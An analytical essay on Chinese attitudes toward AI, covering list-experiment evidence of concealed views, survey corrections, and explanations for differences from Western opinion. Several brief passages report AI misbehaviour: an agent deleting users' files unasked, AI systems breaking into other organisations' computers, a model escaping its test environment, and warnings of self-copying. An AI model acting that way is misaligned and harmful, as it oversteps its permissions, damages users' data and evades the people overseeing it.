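Preference falsification means giving a public answer that differs from one's private view because the private view seems risky or unwelcome. Researchers can't find it by asking people whether they are lying. A list experiment lets respondents reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, used the method in an online survey of 1,602 people in China in spring 2018:

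1. They divided respondents into groups at random.
2. One group saw a list of four kinds of people: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police.
3. Another group saw the same list with "the central government" added.
4. Respondents reported how many items on the list they trusted, but not which ones.
5. The researchers subtracted the first group's average from the second group's.

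If the averages were 2.10 and 2.87 (invented figures), the difference of 0.77 would mean that about 77% of people trust the central government, because the lists were assigned at random and the added item is the only systematic difference between the groups. In the real survey, the list method produced an estimate of 76.7%, but 90.4% of respondents said they trusted the central government when asked directly. This suggests that almost 14% of respondents claimed a trust they didn't feel.

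The method protects people only if they trust some, but not all, of the items on the list, because an answer of "all" or "none" would reveal their opinion of every item. That is why the list includes drug users, whom few people trust.

The main weakness of the list estimate is its imprecision. The 95% confidence interval around the 76.7% runs from 56% to 97%, which includes the direct result, so chance could explain the difference. The evidence of a difference is stronger for a more sensitive subject, the removal of the limit on presidential terms in March 2018. Among respondents who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported the change, but the list estimate was 37%, and the upper end of its interval was below 57%.

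### What the experiments found about the Party

Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares the main Chinese list experiments, which let people answer sensitive questions indirectly. Carter, Carter and Schick ran one such experiment in two online surveys in 2020 and published the results in 2024. With indirect answers, support for Xi Jinping fell from around 95% to between 65% and 70%, and the share who said that fear kept them from protesting rose from 8% to about 40%.

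| Researchers | What respondents supported or trusted | Estimate from the list | Excess in direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang (2012–13 survey, face to face) | Central government | 88% | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu (online) | National leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg (online) | National government | 66% | 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang (online) | Local government | 67% | 5 points |
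| Nicholson and Huang | Central government | 77% | 14 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Removing the term limit | 37% | 23 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick (online) | Xi Jinping | 65–70% | Nearly 30 points |

All of these studies suggest that people overstate their support for the government, though they differ greatly on by how much, and most still find that a majority supports it. Among the trust studies that Nicholson and Huang review, Tang's had the only nationally representative sample and found the least concealment. But his interviewers met respondents face to face, so respondents may not have felt anonymous even in a list experiment. He also asked his questions years earlier, when people may have felt freer.

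Carter, Carter and Schick think true support could be even lower, because people who fear online surveillance may distrust the list too. But the method can also overstate concealment. People who click at random will pick an average of 1.5 items from a three-item list and 2 from a four-item list, and the difference of 0.5 registers as 50% support. In a hypothetical survey where 20% of respondents do this and 90% of the others sincerely support the government, the list would show 82% support. If the careless 20% also tick "agree" on the direct question, that question would show 92%, and researchers would mistake the ten-point gap caused by inattention for fear. Carter, Carter and Schick say that removing inattentive respondents barely changed their results.

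Other methods have produced more evidence that Chinese trust in government is real. *In Government We Trust* (Huang, Intawan and Nicholson) used a test that measures how quickly people link the government with good or bad words. It found that the Chinese public has an automatic trust in government, though this was unrelated to the trust people report. Quick reactions are harder to fake than survey answers, but they could also come from a lifetime of hearing the government praised.

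*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people say "don't know" or refuse to answer on questions about the regime with how often they do so on less sensitive political questions. A large difference suggests that people are keeping quiet. The paper also cites Chinese experiments in which people didn't give more politically correct answers when told that the Party was connected with the survey. This is reassuring unless respondents assume that the authorities can see every survey anyway. Data cleaning could distort the "don't know" test if pollsters use it on questions about AI. Gallup removed some people from its Chinese web survey for choosing "don't know" too often, and a few of them may have been cautious rather than lazy.

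### Is AI as sensitive as politics?

Nobody seems to have published a list experiment on Chinese views of AI. Biały and colleagues classed 12.4% of 251 studies (about 31) as survey experiments but didn't count list experiments separately.

Nicholson and Huang's results suggest that people conceal more of their views the closer a question gets to the top leadership. A question about whether a translation app is useful should be less sensitive than one about local government, where the excess was only five points. Some criticism of AI is also consistent with official statements, since Xi himself has spoken of its "unprecedented risks".

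Corvino and Li identify two of their survey questions as more political, those on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States, and note that the answers matched official preferences. Respondents may also have doubted the promise of anonymity because they were paid through their WeChat IDs. The 85% support for regulation may therefore be somewhat too high, although one American poll found similar support. KPMG's finding that 69% of Chinese respondents consider current safeguards sufficient deserves more suspicion, because disagreeing means criticising the state.

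People may give false answers to make a good impression as well as out of fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other respondents did. Because official campaigns in China celebrate AI, respondents may call it beneficial to avoid seeming backward. People with high incomes also overstated their trust, while those with low incomes didn't. Online panels include too many well-off people, which may inflate the share of respondents who exaggerate.

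Even if the averages were corrected for false answers, explanations based on them could still be wrong. Yang and Lü, who study political trust in China, show that it is hard to know in advance whether false answers make the link between two things look stronger or weaker. Surveys could, for example, overstate or understate how much using AI makes Chinese people trust it.

### What survives the corrections

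The table extends the earlier invented example to include concealment. It starts from 72.5%, the figure that allows for the unsurveyed half, and subtracts the excess that different list experiments found for political questions.

| Correction | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Unsurveyed half at 60% | 72.5% | 45% | 27.5 points |
| Also as sensitive as local government | 67.2% | 45% | 22.2 points |
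| Also as sensitive as central government | 58.8% | 45% | 13.8 points |
| Also as sensitive as the term limit | 49.9% | 45% | 4.9 points |
| Also as sensitive as in Li, Shi and Zhu's study | 44.5% | 45% | None |

It is fairly safe to conclude that Chinese people view today's AI more favourably than Americans do. Guarded answers could explain the whole gap only if people were as guarded about AI products as they were about national leaders in one of the most pessimistic studies, which seems very unlikely. Several pollsters have also found the gap using different questions, though their samples may share the same faults.

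The size of the gap is much less certain, and a difference of 40 or 50 points is probably an overestimate. China's exact rank is also uncertain. It led Vietnam by two points in Gallup's survey, and a small change in either sample could reverse that. Reports of Gallup's early results also differ in how many countries they cover. ABC Color mentions 34, while *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) refers to 37. Gallup plans to publish results for about 140 countries in January 2027.

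The finding that people worry about jobs and skills is also reliable, at least among internet users. Tencent's figure of nearly 80% may overstate national concern, because internet surveys reach many office workers, who have more to fear from today's AI. But if some respondents hid their pessimism, that would make the figure too low, and even after a large downward correction it would still be high. The figures on extinction are not very reliable, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded.

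A better survey of Chinese views on AI is possible. NORC's *Chinese Public Opinion on Current Affairs* describes a nationally representative mobile-phone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China, with interviewers trained in regional dialects and a margin of error of 4.1 points. A pollster could use the same approach for AI, after test interviews in Chinese cities and villages. The pollster could ask separately about today's products, jobs, AGI and extinction, put the questions in random order, and ask the same ones in the United States. People who have never heard of AI should stay in the sample.

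To measure concealment, some respondents would also need to take a list experiment, perhaps through a private link sent to their phones so that they didn't have to answer aloud. The added item could be "the government should slow down the development of AI". This part would be expensive because it needs a large sample. If the number of items people agree with typically varies by about one, a sample of 1,000 split into two groups gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and reducing that to five takes about 6,000 people.

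## Why do Chinese and Western views differ?

People in China like today's AI products more than Americans do, even after reasonable corrections to the surveys. Some American leaders and company founders say that AI could wipe out humanity, but their Chinese counterparts seldom do, and very few people in China work full-time on preventing this. These differences may have separate causes. For example, free chatbots could make shoppers in Hangzhou fond of AI without affecting what a regulator in Beijing thinks about superintelligence.

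### Trust in the state

Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks Americans and Chinese people expect different things from their governments. In a CNN report of September 2026, as summarised by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he says Americans assume that big companies could escape scrutiny if nobody blew the whistle, while the Chinese public strongly believes that the government will step in if something goes wrong. If he is right, an American would worry more about AI than a Chinese person who considers it equally dangerous.

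The same report cites an Edelman poll in which 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a March 2026 *New York Times* article republished in The Star, reports that some Chinese parents say they are comfortable with AI toys because they believe the government wouldn't allow anything harmful.

List experiments suggest that people in China exaggerate their trust in the government, so the 86% figure is probably too high. Trust should also make people less worried about their jobs, but most of the internet users in Tencent's survey feared that AI would devalue their skills. They may expect the government to keep products safe but not to protect their careers.

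Officials may be confident for a different reason. Lily Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting whoever was responsible. A woman quoted in Minval Politika's Russian summary of the article says the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity and take away people's phones, and asks how anyone could convince the Party that something inside a computer is a threat. But cutting the power in a Chinese city wouldn't stop a copy of the system on a server abroad, and Chinese regulators have warned since 2024 that an AI might copy itself.

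### Rising incomes and daily use

Many people in China have seen their incomes rise as new technology arrived. The country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 km by 2025. The writer Afra Wang, quoted in The Star, describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying above her flat. People with such memories may expect AI to improve their lives because earlier inventions did.

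This explanation should work less well for young people. The London Review of Books describes a generation that has always had the internet but is living through an economic slump, with seventy-hour weeks at technology firms and stagnation in other industries. That fits Tencent's finding that younger respondents were more anxious about their jobs. The explanation also works badly in the United States. Few people there have gained more from technology than researchers at leading AI companies, yet some of them are among the most frightened of AI.

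People may also like AI because they use it every day. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told CNN that most Chinese people first encounter AI as a cheap product and only later as a subject of debate, so they judge it by what it does for them. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away cash and luxury cars to attract users. *The Star* also reports that the KPMG study found 69% of Chinese people, compared with 35% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, so that study is probably the unnamed source of Xinhua's 69%.

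In a Morgan Stanley survey cited by CNN, 80% of Chinese respondents use AI at least once a week, compared with 54% in the United States. Even if every weekly user approved of AI and nobody else did, that difference would explain only 26 points of the 47-point gap in answers to Ipsos's question about net benefit. The real gap in opinion is probably smaller than 47 points, but use probably also explains less than 26 points of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it.

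### China's last bus

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, first published in Asterisk, that much of the Chinese enthusiasm for AI is really fear. She traces that fear to the 1990s.

In 1997 the Chinese government decided to consolidate its strategic enterprises and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. In Tiexi, an industrial district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were out of work by the late 1990s. They lost more than their wages, because their work units had also provided housing, medical care, childcare and pensions.

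The same reforms made other people rich. Hong Kong investors set up more than 65,000 factories in southern China's Pearl River Delta, where the economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. The state offered laid-off workers allowances, training and tax exemptions, but the money was too little or didn't arrive. Many people came to believe that those who stayed poor were lazy or unskilled. Officials described the reforms as historically inevitable, implying that individuals could only adapt.

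The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting outlook a "last bus" mentality, in which people fear that if they miss the current opportunity, they will be left behind for good. Qian argues that this fear has since spread through Chinese society and that people feel it about each new trend. Around 2000 the trend was English, and tens of thousands of people gathered in stadiums to scream English phrases. In the late 2010s it was coding, and in 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses.

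In 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that can sort a user's email and book travel, became a craze. People queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install it, despite official warnings about its security. Zhao told Semafor that what looked like grassroots adoption was "closer to grassroots career panic". The craze faded when users found that the agent could delete their files without being asked.

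If Qian is right, the enthusiasm is less useful to Beijing than many American analysts assume, because frightened people waste money, fall for scams and install insecure software.

Popular commentary supports her. Lavender Au, a British writer in Beijing, writes in a 2026 *Guardian* essay that 9.9-yuan online courses warn ordinary people they have only two years to catch up. Everyone she asked had a backup plan in case AI took their job, and she knows data analysts and software engineers who are waiting to be dismissed. She writes that people who lose their jobs this way rarely blame the company or the technology, but ask whether they did enough to improve their AI skills. This closely resembles what Qian says about the 1990s.

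Today's economy may explain the fear just as well as the layoffs do. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese consumers are holding back on spending partly because they fear losing their jobs, while a long property slump has reduced household wealth. Someone in that position might rush to learn OpenClaw without having heard of Tiexi, and the most anxious workers are too young to remember the layoffs. Qian argues that decades of competition passed the mentality on. A pollster could test this by comparing Liaoning, the province around Shenyang, with Guangdong in the Pearl River Delta. If the layoffs still matter, people in Liaoning should be more afraid of falling behind than people of the same age and occupation in Guangdong.

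Some of the OpenClaw users also don't fit Qian's argument, such as the retirees she mentions in the queues, who had no careers to save. They may have been curious, or afraid of being unable to manage daily life without AI, as many older people were when shops stopped taking cash. There may also be no poll result that could count against her argument, because even excitement can be interpreted as hidden fear. It would help to ask people whether they would still want to use AI if nobody else did.

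Her argument applies best to students and office workers, but people also fear that the country will fall behind. Chinese schoolchildren learn that the last imperial dynasty missed the industrial revolution and that foreign powers then humiliated the country. openDemocracy writes that people in China see the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes who defend the nation's destiny. Officials who grew up with this history have a reason to reject a slowdown even if they take the risks seriously.

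### Disputes over automation

Some workers do resist automation. Semafor reports the rumoured protest by Wuhan taxi drivers as fact, though Sheehan found no trace of it online. State media at first had little sympathy for people who feared automation. Xinhua compared opponents of self-driving cars to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine.

ChinaTalk says the tone softened as the complaints continued. A labour arbitration panel in Beijing in December 2025 and a court in Hangzhou in April 2026 rejected the argument that an employer may dismiss someone simply because AI can do the work more cheaply. The authorities publicised both decisions as model cases. Workers can't form independent unions, and the state decides which disputes receive attention, so people who sue are often testing what the government wants. Even so, Qian's view that people can only adapt is a little too bleak, because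 some complained when they had a way to do so, and officials adjusted.

Some of the people who build the models are anxious too. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make calculations run fast on a chip, and expects AI to match his work within six months to a year. He says he keeps going because other companies would end his career even if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, in the translation from ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

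Liu expects society to end up either under communism or in the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies own the best technology. He particularly fears an Anthropic monopoly. Readers on Chinese technology sites mostly agreed with him, and some dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as alarmism. Liu is as gloomy as many American researchers, but he fears the people who will control AI.

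### Philosophy and religion

Liang Fang, who heads AI safety at Concordia AI, gives Kuo a cultural explanation. According to Minval Politika's summary, she says Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity. In this view, everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see technology as a companion rather than a destroyer. The summary contrasts this with the Western story of Frankenstein, whose creature turns on its maker.

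Such traditions may influence which stories and images come to mind when people think about AI, but they don't determine how much people worry. Zhao Tingyang drew on *tianxia*, an idea at least as old, when he argued that superintelligence is an existential risk. Semafor traces the Communist Party's faith in technology to students and intellectuals of the early twentieth century who wanted "Mr. Science" to cure China's weakness. Many of them blamed traditional culture for that weakness, so the Party's optimism about technology comes partly from a rejection of tradition.

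### Too few chips to be afraid

Kyle Chan gives a more technical explanation in *China is scared of AI* (September 2026). He writes that Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but because they have limited computing power and progress more slowly, they think AI takeoff is still far away. Policymakers seem to agree.

Several Chinese developers, including Eric Xu of Huawei, have said much the same. Jie Cai, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Kuo that people in the industry still think AI is at a very early stage. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes how Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting 8,192 of them in one system, which helps with training models but does much less to make them cheap to run.

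A company that is behind can also leave safety work to those ahead. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. In the same article, Qian suggests that each country imagines the kind of AGI its strengths favour. Americans have plenty of chips and expect a sudden explosion driven by software. Chinese researchers have fewer chips but a strong robotics industry, and tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly from contact with the physical world.

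This could explain why Chinese developers think their own models are safe, but not why they would be calm about American ones, since a system that escaped in California could reach China within seconds. Tang Jie also expects superintelligence despite the chip shortage, so a lag doesn't always make it seem distant.

### What the media leave out

Chinese censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes, and the state promotes AI as a source of growth. Chinese readers therefore see more of AI's successes than its failures, which probably makes them like AI more.

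State media report warnings of extinction, so censorship can't explain why such talk is rare in China. On 10 September 2026, Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within this decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report's headline as a "Doomsday Warning". State outlets also covered the attack on Hugging Face widely, according to Chan.

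These stories were about American companies, and editors may be less willing to print similar ones about Chinese AI. But Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Concordia AI publishes risk scores for 47 leading models, including scores for loss of control, in both Chinese and English. People in China can therefore read about the danger, though censorship may still lead them to think of it as a mainly American problem.

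### Money and careers

A ChinaTalk writer who lived in Beijing met many talented people there who wanted to work on AI safety, but their families and society expected them to get a "real" job eventually. The writer says a person can earn a very good living by worrying about AI in San Francisco or London, while in China it's "more of a hobby", and concludes that the main obstacle is "not ideological but material".

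In the United States and Europe, rich donors have paid for much of this work. ChinaTalk's rough estimate is $250 million to $600 million a year. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, so an equal sum would be 1% to 3% of the Chinese total. Companies provide 77% of Chinese donations, and most of the money goes to established causes such as health and education.

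Two laws from 2016 contribute to this. The Charity Law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and encourages donors to support causes the state has approved. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved partner, supervised by the public security authorities. One researcher found that many Chinese non-profits used to get 80–90% of their funding from abroad and now get a similar share from domestic sources.

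State-backed institutions do most of the remaining work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia's database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also develops its own models. State researchers are less free to spend years on an idea that officials find strange. When the writer became interested in AI safety in 2019, many ideas that are now fairly mainstream in the West still sounded like science fiction.

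The shortage of money may result from low concern. China has 539 billionaires, by *Forbes*'s count, and ChinaTalk says that one or two of them could finance a sizeable safety research field. If none has, perhaps none is worried enough. The restrictions on foreign funding are better evidence for the material explanation, because they would hold back the field even if people in China were very worried. But neither law stops a company from funding safety research, as Zhipu has promised to do.

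Lack of funding is a good explanation for why China has so few independent safety researchers. It may also indirectly affect the views of officials and journalists, who hear fewer warnings if nobody is paid to prepare them. But it explains almost nothing about why the public likes chatbots.

### Comparing people within each country

Each explanation also implies something about differences among people in China, which are easier to interpret than national averages.

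| Explanation | Group it could explain | What we should find within China |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the state | The public; in another form, officials | People who trust the government less also like AI less |
| Rising incomes | Mainly older people | Regions that prospered are keener than those that declined |
| Daily use | The public | People who start using AI come to like it more |
| Last bus | Students and office workers | People with secure jobs rush less to adopt new tools |
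| Philosophy and religion | Everyone | Views vary little and change slowly |
| Limited computing power | Developers and officials | Worry grows as Chinese models improve |
| Media control | The public | People who read foreign news are more worried |
| Money and careers | Safety researchers | Safety work grows wherever someone pays for it |

Culture is the weakest explanation. Zeng Yi fears extinction while Yang Jianlei calls AI a tool, though both come from the same culture. Official language has also changed quickly. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported in August 2024 that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities. Regulators published their first AI takeover scenario a month later, and in November 2026 *Qiushi* printed a warning about human survival. Changes in AI systems over those two years explain this shift better than Chinese philosophy,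 which can't have changed much in that time.

Experts helped to change how Chinese officials talk about AI. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 study of China's AI safety association traces official interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists who raised concerns in the late 2010s, though officials still ranked safety below economic growth.

The explanation based on computing power is more convincing because it allows for views to change. Chinese models became more capable in 2026, and official warnings became stronger. But American AI systems broke into other organisations' computers in the same months, so officials may have been reacting to those incidents more than to progress at home.

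American developers also differ from one another. According to Cognitive Revolution, most of the American advantage in safety on Concordia's monitor disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. Those two companies explain the gap better than any national attitude to risk does.

There is little direct evidence for several rows of the table. Pollsters could provide some at low cost by publishing their Chinese results broken down by region, occupation and type of employer.

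### The comparison with climate change

In *How China became climate-pilled* (August 2026), Chan describes how Chinese officials came to take climate change seriously after it had looked like a foreign concern. China helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on emissions for years. Its economy was growing so fast that peak electricity demand often exceeded supply by 10–20%. Some commentators wrote of a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West used climate change to hold China back. Chinese newspapers made a very similar accusation about Amodei's plan in 2026.

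Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China, and reported in 2006 that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan. Talk of a conspiracy then stopped, possibly in part because of censorship. Chan thinks officials could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously in the same way, if they see them as a threat to China. They wouldn't need to believe in AGI first. If Chan is right, a risk assessment by Chinese agencies would probably do more to persuade officials than another American open letter.

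However, taking climate change seriously didn't make Beijing accept foreign limits. In 2007, a year after the assessment, President Hu Jintao said that developed countries should cut emissions first and that development was the top priority for poorer ones. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, reports that Xi promised in September 2025 to cut emissions by 7–10% by 2035, which critics consider too little. Chinese officials could likewise become convinced that AI might escape human control and still refuse to slow down.

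China also had other reasons to act on climate change. It imports more oil and gas than any other country, so solar panels and electric cars made it more secure while also creating large industries. Chan argues that these benefits were not the only motive, since China is also trying to move away from coal, which it has plenty of. Some AI safety work could bring similar benefits, such as better defences against hackers. But no industry would profit from training a powerful model more slowly, and a country that did so alone might fall behind.

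The twelve agencies could also measure droughts and floods in China. But much of the evidence about runaway AI comes from American companies, which many Chinese readers suspect of exaggerating for commercial reasons. Incidents involving Chinese models, such as Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, may be harder to dismiss.

Another difference is that officials may have less time to decide whether the danger from AI is real. China's own assessment came eighteen years after the UN panel was founded, and officials won't have that long if Tang Jie is right about how soon AI will improve itself.
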